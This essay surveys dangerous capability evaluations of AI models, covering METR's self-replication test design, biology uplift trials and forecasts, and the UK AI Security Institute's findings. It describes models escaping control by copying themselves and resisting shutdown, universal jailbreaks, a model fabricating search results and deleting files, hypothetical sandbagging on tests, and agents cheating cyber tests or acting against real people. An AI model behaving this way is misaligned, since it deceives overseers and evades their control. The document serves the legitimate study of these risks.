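# The Case for Dangerous Capability Evaluations as the Best Available Evidence on AI Risk

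## What dangerous capability evaluations are and why people defend them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not it would do so in normal use. The systems tested are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and that developers then connect to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests on their own models. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and non-profit groups such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) also run them.

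Developers need such tests because a model's abilities emerge in training rather than being programmed in, and developers often discover them later. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that a company could therefore end up with a model skilled in deception, cyberattack or weapons design without having sought those skills. They were concerned with harms on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

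### Capability, inclination and safeguards

A general benchmark is usually a fixed set of questions with known answers, and its score lets researchers compare models. A dangerous capability test can look similar. Thomas Broadley, an engineer at METR when it was still called ARC Evals, put benchmarks and his own team's work in one category in a set of slides, since both examine a model's behaviour to find out what it can do. However, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Daniel Filan in the 2024 interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that her team begins with a specific story of how a catastrophe might happen and works backwards to a measurement. The result is a protocol as well as a set of tasks. Testers remove accidental causes of failure on practice tasks before running the tasks that count. Barnes also said that a medical or legal exam is a fair guide to how good a human professional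 will be, but a much worse guide to what a model can do in practice.

What Shevlane and colleagues call alignment evaluations test whether a model would use a dangerous ability, for instance by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals nobody gave it. Capability tests deliberately leave that question out. Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Barnes had a more practical reason for starting with capability. When her team tried to get the models of early 2023 to do dangerous things, the models failed because they lacked the skill, not because they refused.

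Safeguard tests separately check whether refusals, filters and monitoring hold up against a person determined to get past them. A company can have a very capable model behind good safeguards, or a weak model with none. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described safeguard tests as rudimentary and lacking common standards. This matters because once a model has a dangerous ability, safety arguments have to rest on these tests.

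A related kind of study measures uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the means they already had. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) excludes these studies from its definition of a capability evaluation because they treat the AI's help as an intervention and measure its effect on human subjects.

### One test from beginning to end

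Barnes (2023), in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, described a test whose steps still serve as a template, although the models of that time were far weaker than today's. In the threat scenario, a model spreads by itself. Someone steals its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or it runs unnoticed among millions of customer requests. The model then acquires money and computing power, makes copies of itself and becomes hard to shut down. Her team picked this scenario because many different routes to catastrophe seemed to involve it.

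Next the testers identify the activities the scenario would require, which here include renting a server, installing a copy of the model on it, deceiving people for money, and improving the software that lets the model use a computer. They then turn each activity into a task they can run repeatedly and score, which loses some realism. For example, testers cannot let a model defraud real people, so a human plays the victim. Barnes told Filan that the closest stand-in for the real threat might be a single task lasting several weeks and costing thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Evaluators mostly use a larger number of shorter tasks, which are cheaper and give results that depend less on luck.

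The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to bring out the model's best performance. Barnes's team wrote a program to run the model's commands and return the output, let the model hand subtasks to fresh copies of itself, and planned to train it further in using these tools. Testers also corrected some mistakes by hand. A model that succeeds after three corrections is close to having the ability, while one that makes a new kind of error after each correction is far from it.

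One task was to change the model's own program so that it displayed how much more text the model could take in. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then among the most capable public models, divided the job sensibly and searched the right file. The search returned nothing, but the model reported matches and invented a summary of them. It also tended to delete the files on its own server. Barnes concluded that further training alone would not fix it.

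A score from a dangerous capability evaluation depends on the model's prompts, tools and computing budget as well as the model itself, so Carro and colleagues want evaluators to record all of these. The score must also inform a decision. In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Barnes (2024) aimed for a number that rises as models become more dangerous and whose absolute value shows when extra precautions are needed. A stated level at which those precautions are needed is called a capability threshold.

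A success and a failure do not carry equal weight. If a model completes the task, it can do at least that much, and the result is a lower bound on its ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong prompt. Some invented numbers show the size of the difference. Suppose an evaluator gives a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects an ability the model has, is 60%, and a model without the ability passes 2% of the time through luck or prior sight of the answers. Bayes' rule then gives:

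- after a pass, 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.016), or about 88%;
- after a fail, 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.784), or about 9%.

A pass makes it very likely that the model has the capability, while a fail only halves the probability. If better elicitation raises the sensitivity to 95%, the probability after a pass rises only slightly, to 92%, but the probability after a fail drops to about 1%. Most of the work in this field goes into making failures more informative.

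People disagree about how far it has succeeded. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says current tests are extremely likely to miss important threats or draw out too little of what models can do, though it grants that evaluators may have advantages over attackers, such as access to versions without safety training. Barnes conceded to Filan that there was no good evidence of upper bounds on what models can do. She added that after GPT-4's release, the public discovered fewer unexpected abilities in it than her team, which had tested it beforehand, had forecast.

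Passing an evaluation shows that a model can do the task, but how well this predicts harm in the world still depends on how faithfully the testers translated the threat into the task.

### Where the idea came from

Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, ARC Evals, then a team within the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the models could spread on their own. In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues, 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and other research groups, turned this early work into a general scheme. Test results would inform decisions about whether to train a model, whether and how to release it, what to report to outsiders, and how heavily to guard it.

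That left open what a company should do after a bad result. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023 before the group took the name METR, proposed that each developer state in advance which dangerous abilities its protections could handle and what it would do if a model went beyond them, up to and including a pause. If a model could help to make biological weapons, for example, the developer would need security strong enough to prevent theft of the weights before building it, and monitoring against misuse before releasing it. Such a promise is called an if-then commitment. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to protections; Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy.

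### What the defenders claim

The case for the tests is really several claims, and a person could accept some and reject others.

The main argument for these evaluations, on which the others depend, is about evidence. AI has not yet helped cause a pandemic, so anyone who wants observations as well as arguments must test the dangerous step under controlled conditions. Defenders go further and call the tests the only direct empirical evidence on harms that have not yet happened, though a test directly shows only the ability, and the harm must be inferred. In a 2026 account of METR's purpose, Barnes described the general principle as keeping the world from being taken by surprise by an AI catastrophe. She described METR's strategy as continuing to answer the question of how dangerous current and near-future systems are, and "to explain not persuade".

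Defenders also argue that testing builds state capacity, meaning a government's own staff, tools, access and knowledge for judging a technology and acting on it. Shevlane and colleagues urged policymakers to track dangerous capabilities systematically and fund outside testing, and asked developers to help governments become able to write any rules they might need. Barnes would leave part of this work to independent bodies. She values an expert group with few conflicts of interest that can advise the world and act as a counterweight to AI companies, and she notes that a non-profit can do some things a government cannot.

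If-then commitments need an "if" that somebody can check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original policy as an answer to risks that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly. According to a summary of the political argument by Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, anyone who wants to restrict AI needs a way to define thresholds. Most policymakers doubt that AI will be a big deal, but would want much more regulation if they came to believe it. A rule that takes effect only after a future test result is therefore easier to agree on today, and it lets those who expect danger build a track record. METR's 2023 post makes the same appeal to both camps, provided the tests are accurate enough. The commitments have run into difficulties, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts how Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, arguing that it would fall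 behind if it slowed down alone.

Evaluations can also inform the public. Shevlane and colleagues expected test results to feed incident reports, published risk assessments, scientific papers and demonstrations for people with no technical training. Some campaigners for a halt to AI development reply that no scientific result will replace advocacy, because lawmakers know too little about AI to understand a score without explanation. Barnes's 2026 account contains a partial answer, which is that political will may grow later for other reasons, and good measurements could then make the response better informed.

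Defenders also argue that if testing before release becomes ordinary practice, a company that skips it will have to explain itself, and the burden of proof will move from the people who worry about a model to the people who want to sell it. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to stop promising investors and customers particular release dates, so that a bad test result could delay a model. Holden Karnofsky developed the idea of responsible scaling with METR. In his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalled hoping that a company would work hard on protections to avoid the embarrassment of publicly falling short of a standard, even if its promises were not ironclad.

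Defenders also say that the tests improve with use, and they rarely claim that the tests are already good. Barnes told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that the quality of evaluations was far below what it should be. In 2023 she planned to revise the threat scenarios and the tests for each generation of models.

Finally, defenders claim that testing is a feasible first step towards law. In 2023, Barnes proposed writing a very good standard, persuading a few friendly companies to adopt it, and then asking governments to make it compulsory, reasoning that officials are glad to use work that someone else has finished. *RSPs are pauses done right* describes a similar path, in which governments see the system working inside companies and base binding rules on it. METR's post calls voluntary policies a first step, not a substitute for regulation.

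Each of these claims could turn out false while the others stood.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Tests give direct evidence on harms that have not happened | Theory or expert forecasts judge models equally well, or attackers later do what tests appeared to rule out |
| Testing builds state capacity | Governments that test learn no more than governments that read company reports |
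| Tests make if-then commitments workable | Nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, or models cross it and the protections do not follow |
| Results inform the public | Published reports omit the methods and numbers that an outsider would need |
| Testing shifts norms and the burden of proof | Companies shorten or skip tests at no cost to themselves |
| Tests improve with use | Each new generation of models outgrows the tests faster than evaluators can replace them |
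| Testing is a first step towards law | Legislators ignore the practice, or settle for a weak version that crowds out a stronger one |

### What "best available" means

The claim that the tests are the best available evidence is comparative, so it can be true even if the tests are weak, and it can stop being true if better evidence becomes available. The defence therefore depends on the alternatives, of which four matter most.

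Researchers can use theory to reason about what kinds of behaviour training is likely to reward; Shevlane and colleagues mention studying a model's incentives during training. Theory can apply to systems that do not exist yet, which no test can do, but it seldom settles whether the model due for release next month can write a working exploit. Expert judgement is quick and takes in many considerations at once, but experts on AI disagree widely and have few past catastrophes to check their judgement against. Incidents show what happens when real people use AI, but they provide evidence only after somebody has been hurt or nearly hurt.

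Training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is the main proxy regulators use. A developer can know it before training begins and without elaborate testing. But it is a crude measure, because better algorithms yield more ability from the same amount of calculation, and a compute figure doesn't show whether that ability is in biology or poetry.

Dangerous capability evaluations depend on theory and expert judgment. A test begins with a theory of how harm could occur, and experts write its tasks and often mark the answers, so errors in the theory or the experts' judgment affect the score. But the results can also show that the theory or the experts were wrong. Shevlane and colleagues therefore call evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and they say it does not cover some dangers, including those that depend mainly on how AI interacts with social, political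 and economic forces.

The ranking can also change as models improve. *RSPs are pauses done right* observes that while models are weak, the argument for safety depends almost entirely on capability tests, because they show that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. Once a model can do it, another capability test adds little, and the most important evidence is about whether the safeguards hold and whether the model would use the ability unprompted.

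## Biological weapons: tests compared with theory and expert forecasts

Theory, expert forecasts and test results are all available on whether a language model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Specialists argued about this before anyone had measured anything. Two panels of forecasters then made numerical predictions that could be checked against test results.

### What stops an amateur

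Few people know how to work with dangerous viruses, and most of them learned it over years from other specialists. One theory is that this shortage of expertise protects the public, and that a model that answers questions like a patient specialist would weaken the protection. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) take this view in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* and warn that a growing number of people could gain enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse.

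On the other theory, knowledge was never the main obstacle. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and find it hard to write down or teach. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person, and that being able to describe a dangerous experiment is very different from being able to carry it out. Materials and equipment are also limits. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares the route to a weapon to a ladder. A state laboratory has already built most of the rungs and a lone novice very few, so the same model moves them different distances toward a weapon.

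Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, dispute the reassuring version of the second theory. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose researchers also led the Virology Capabilities Test described below. They argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, whereas diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and they note that thousands of students, some still at school, learn laboratory work every year. However, most of those students have teachers and a working laboratory, so their success is weaker evidence about a person working alone.

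The two sides mainly disagree about how fast a novice can learn the relevant skills and whether a model's advice speeds up that learning, and neither can settle this by argument.

### Written tests

The first controlled studies, in early 2024, measured what people could write. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave some in each group only the internet and the rest the internet plus a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On questions about creating a biological threat, biologists with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. At RAND, an American research organisation, Mouton, Lucas and Guest compared attack plans written with and without a language model by 36 people of varying expertise. Plans written with one model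 scored slightly higher and those written with another slightly lower, but chance could explain both differences. The models in the RAND study were public ones, which sometimes refused to help.

These studies supported the view that the models of the time added little to a search engine. Those models are now several generations old.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, asks about practical problems in virology experiments and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, many of which include images. Each question presents four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select all the true ones and no false ones, so a random guess has at most a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except a language model or a colleague.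 They scored 21.1% on the text-only questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the test, a figure that *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) repeats in its survey of models in science. It outscored 94% of the expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. The result surprised people on both sides, since the questions were meant to capture the troubleshooting advice that a novice would otherwise need from an experienced colleague. However, Götting and colleagues tested the model by itself, and did not test whether a novice could get the same advice from it and use it.

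Later studies again tested people using AI models. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons, some using only the internet and others using Claude models without their usual protections. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), participants using the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored higher and made fewer errors that expert graders considered important. Anthropic then added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4.

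UK AISI also found a large effect. In a study that CSIS reports, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet. This means they were less than 4.7 times as likely to succeed, because odds differ from probabilities. If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with the model would have.

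Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest of these studies, covering eight sets of tasks done on paper or on a computer. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without language models, and 47 with a technical background did longer coding tasks either with or without them. The most demanding tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. Nearly nine in ten said the models' safeguards had given them little difficulty.

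The multiplier is less dramatic because novices started from a low base. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports accuracy of about 5% without models and 17% with them, so assisted novices still got most answers wrong. The comparison with experts may also favor the novices, who had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question. The sample is small, and some participants found a few of the questions online. Even so, the lower end of the interval is well above 1. Mid-2025 models gave amateurs substantial help with written biology, whereas the 2024 studies had suggested that earlier models did not.

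### Laboratory trials

Laboratory evidence has been much scarcer. Último Segundo reports that Anthropic tried a basic laboratory exercise in 2024 and found no sign that Claude improved performance.

Romero-Severson and colleagues then ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten attempted a common, harmless three-day procedure, five using OpenAI's o1 model and the internet and five using the internet alone. Three of the five with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with the model and three without it had finished. An expert helped participants who got stuck, so these results don't show how many would have finished alone. In an earlier version of the study, a ChatGPT model with vision and speech repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button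 on machines that had none. The group concluded that uplift studies of this kind will usually be too small for statistical significance, and that researchers should focus on recording in detail where and why people fail.

The largest study came from Active Site, a research non-profit. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. A random draw then gave 76 of them the internet and 77 the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble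 the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Hong and colleagues told them what to achieve but not how, and the scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The team had registered in advance that its main measure would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did so, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). Results for the separate tasks, which the trial team also reported in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, were more favourable to the models.

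| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few finishers, one or two lucky people could reverse the main result. Participants had to succeed with the cells before they could attempt the virus, so anyone who managed both the DNA and the virus had finished the core sequence. If success at those two tasks had been unrelated, about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the model group would have managed both. The real shares were two to three times as high, which suggests that the same few able people tended to succeed at everything. Their ability probably mattered more than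 which group they were in.

Because the main measure was so sparse, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. The best estimate was that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. People with language models also got further through the steps of each task and succeeded with the cells about six days sooner.

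The trial's null result is good evidence against the very large effect that many people feared, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a trial with 150 participants would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Real success rates were far lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. These are sensitivities in the sense used earlier. Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that models had no effect or that they doubled the odds, and the false alarm rate was 5%. The null result would lower their probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%. The same calculation for a tripling gives about 22%.

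The task-by-task results also fit neither theory well. If models supply knowledge and manual skill remains the bottleneck, the models should have helped most with computer work and least with lab work. Yet they helped most with keeping cells alive, which depends on sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells, and which more than half the participants managed without AI. Assembling DNA begins with a choice that a person can make entirely on a computer, but the models gave no advantage on that task.

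### Why the written and laboratory results differ

A written test and a laboratory trial measure different things, for several reasons. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in benchmarks such as the VCT, using the right technical terms. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests for the same reason that people with some university biology may gain more from a model than complete beginners do.

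Novices also fail to use models to their full ability. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a photograph to ask what was going wrong, and heavier users did no better with the cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. A video can show a movement that text can only describe. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found a related weakness on written tasks, where models did comparatively worse if the task called for an expert's intuition about the best approach.

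The models also made mistakes. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right components before doing any physical work. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many had requested several components and then used the wrong ones. The new analysis found that only 29 people went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. This raises the estimated success rate at the bench among people with a sound plan from about one in five to about two in five.

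This puts part of the blame on the models' advice rather than the novices' lab skills. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and they expect that repeating the trial with newer models would show more uplift. But the novices who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers, and nobody can know how the others would have done with a sound plan. The 41% is best read as an upper limit, which is how Rodriguez and colleagues present it.

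Machines may also take over some of the manual lab work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) is a set of computer-based biology tasks on which leading models match or exceed experts. It also included a physical test, in which an OpenAI model wrote a protocol for assembling DNA and ran it successfully on a laboratory robot. This setup is far from what an amateur would have at home, but manual skill could become less of a bottleneck for anyone with access to such equipment.

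Researchers can run a written test on every new model within days. Low scores were reassuring while models still got them, but a high score doesn't show whether a model helps anyone in a laboratory. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), for instance, states that its test of experimental planning does not measure whether a model improves results at the bench. A laboratory trial measures that directly, and it includes the confusion and wasted effort that a real novice would go through. It can also understate the danger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since a determined person might practise for longer or use better tools built on top of the model. But their trial could also overstate the danger, because it supplied the equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to find.

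Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, discussed these trade-offs in a post for METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the costs of two leading biology benchmarks. The real constraint was time and people, as four people worked on it for more than a year and AI companies launched four new frontier models while it ran. He proposes a large trial about every six months, covering several models at once, to check whether the quicker written tests still predict anything. Companies would keep using the written tests for each release between trials. He accepts that this works only where a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights. Active Site plans to repeat the trial, but nobody has yet published one of similar size with 2026 models.

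### What the forecasters expected

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about AI and epidemics. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% in a scenario where AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

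Most participants expected that to happen only after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, FRI and SecureBio found that o3 already matched such a team. FRI thought models had probably also reached a second capability on its list, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats. Most participants' forecasts for written ability were at least five years too late.

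Forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. Before Active Site released its results, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median answers.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
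|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Measured result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. There were only 17 of them, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain. The superforecasters' forecast for the internet-only group was close to the result, but they also expected models to double the success rate. The trial did not find a doubling, though it was too small to rule one out.

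The experts did get some things right. The laboratory results don't contradict their view that the most worrying scenario, in which AI lets a large share of ordinary people make a dangerous virus, was still some way off in 2025. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, took a similar view in September 2026. He told the New York Times, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr, that chatbots had a relatively limited net effect on current biosecurity risk and that he worried more about future models trained directly on biological data.

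Both surveys favour testing over expert judgement, but FRI scored the forecasts against test results, so the comparison could not have favoured the experts. It does show that experts are bad at predicting how models and novices will perform on tests, and that they err in both directions, since they were not worried enough about the written tests and too worried about the laboratory. It does not show whether test results predict real attacks any better than experts do.

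The experts' conditional forecast was also a poor predictor of their later opinions. In the first survey, the median expert said that a result like o3's would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%. By the second survey, o3 had produced that result, yet the median estimate for 2028 was 0.3% again. The panels and question wording differed, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, it seems people discounted the score on the written test once they had it, perhaps because it came so easily.

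### Whether results can settle the argument

Some critics doubt that any of these results can resolve a dispute between theories. They argue that a score means nothing without added assumptions. A program that only stored the answers to a virology test would get full marks but be useless to anyone in a laboratory. A model that recognised test questions and deliberately got them wrong would look harmless but might be dangerous. The critics don't claim that today's models are like this. They argue that people dismiss such possibilities because of what they already believe about AI, and that people with different beliefs will read the same score differently.

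Rodriguez and colleagues recount that some people took the laboratory trial's null result as proof that tacit knowledge protects us, while others took it to mean only that mid-2025 models were not good enough. The figures, 5.2% against 6.6%, are consistent with both readings.

The results do not fit every explanation, though. If hand skill is the barrier, repeating the study with better models should give much the same result. If bad advice was the problem, the group using the models should do better than the group without them. The transcripts already provide some evidence on this, since many participants went wrong before they had picked up any equipment. Someone who began with the tacit-knowledge theory can still hold it, but has to accept that it explains fewer of the failures than it seemed to in February. The same goes for the belief that a high VCT score means a novice can do the work,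 an unstated assumption behind much of the alarm in 2025 that Hong and colleagues made testable.

Parry and colleagues also found that people with very different views could agree beforehand on what a result would mean. They asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 5% of the group without. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, with increases in every group of forecasters. It reached 1.3% when the imagined success rate for novices was 50%. People who make such forecasts in advance will find it harder to explain the result away later. The range of opinion also narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the actual trial's results, but they had also seen one another's answers, which may account for some of the agreement.

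The objection is stronger for the last step, from what novices can do to how likely an epidemic is. Before the trial, the middle half of the forecasters' estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Those who had predicted the trial most accurately had a median of 0.18%, not far from everyone else's. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If the disagreement had been mainly about laboratory skill, the trial should have resolved more of it. Much of it must concern other things, such as how many people would want to cause an epidemic, whether they could get the materials, and whether a trained biologist with a model is more dangerous than a novice. Researchers could study the last of these in a laboratory, but Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because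 experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

For the remaining questions, expert judgement is still the only evidence available. The first FRI panel estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the yearly risk of an epidemic would be 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept model weights private and guarded against misuse, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. No trial has measured that reduction, so a government deciding whether to pass such a law has to work with the panel's estimate.

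## The UK AI Security Institute and government expertise

A government that relies on expert estimates of biological risk needs officials who can judge those estimates. Defenders of dangerous capability evaluations claim that running the tests gives a state such officials, along with knowledge it would otherwise lack. The UK AI Security Institute is the best case for checking this claim because it has had more money than any other government testing body. State capacity here means staff, tools, access to models, findings, and influence on decisions, and the evidence is strong for some of these and weak for others.

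### Staff and money

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created the institute in November 2023, when he hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* (2026), critics said it might slow innovation or duplicate work companies already did. The institute, usually called AISI, is not a regulator and cannot approve or ban a model.

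AISI hired quickly. By February 2024, according to its progress reports, it had recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, brought in 23 researchers and begun testing models before their release. By May, its technical team had more than 30 researchers. It now has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI, according to its recruitment page.

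Much of this growth is due to funding. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, put the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and its 2025 government award at £240 million, which presumably covers several years. AISI still pays less than private companies, but in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with bringing top technical people into government.

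These numbers show that the state has bought expertise. The institute's software is better evidence of how good that expertise is, because outside specialists have chosen to use it.

### Software that other testers use

In spring 2024 AISI published Inspect, a free toolkit for testing AI models. Researchers can use it to build repeatable, multi-step tests, score the results, compare models and log in detail what each model did. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests.

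Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, dropped its own software after trying Inspect for three months. Apollo said Inspect had features that would have taken it months to build, including secure spaces where a model can run code. METR built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. AISI says more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main program. Other governments also use Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its users include evaluators in the United States.

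Apollo and METR's adoption of Inspect is good evidence of engineering skill, since both specialise in testing models and could have kept their own tools. But a person can write excellent testing software without knowing which dangers matter. Some of the skill is also outside the civil service, as JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, is the founder of a separate organisation called Meridian Labs.

In June 2026 AISI also published an Engineering Playbook, which explains how to build the other infrastructure a serious test needs, such as safe places to run untrusted code and a way to audit requests to companies' models. AISI's own safeguards had gaps. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI reported that after AI agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened its controls.

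The institute also shares methods with its counterparts abroad. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, which completed its first shared guidance in July 2026.

### What two years of testing found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is its first public account of its results and covers more than 30 systems. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of cyber tasks that a person with less than a year's experience could do, and by late 2025 they completed about half. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could finish some tasks needing more than ten years of experience. Success on simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself onto other computers, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI had seen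 no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted.

In the biology tests, models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid (a small circular piece of DNA) but struggled to finish the design, for instance because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. This fits the Active Site trial, where access to models gave novices no advantage at assembling DNA.

AISI also found jailbreaks, or ways past a system's safeguards, for every system it tested. Finding one took experts 40 times as much effort on one model as on another released six months earlier. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont (2025), the institute's director at the time, wrote that joint biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many harmful requests.

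He also cited 62,000 vulnerabilities from a separate exercise with the security company Gray Swan. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, so about 3% succeeded, which makes the figure less alarming than it sounds. The more useful finding is that every model failed at least once.

Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told Computer Weekly that the Trends Report was the most robust public evidence from any government body on the pace of AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this because AISI combined results across models without ranking companies and withheld details of its riskiest tests to prevent misuse. AISI accepts that it may underestimate what models can do, and in July 2026 it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Raconteur noted that AISI had published only two detailed evaluations of named models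 at the time, and that OpenAI and Anthropic objected to differences between British and American testing methods.

### A simulated attack on a company network

In December 2025, models still struggled with realistic cyber challenges that required success at several stages, according to trade association techUK's summary of the Trends Report. Four months later, a model completed such a challenge.

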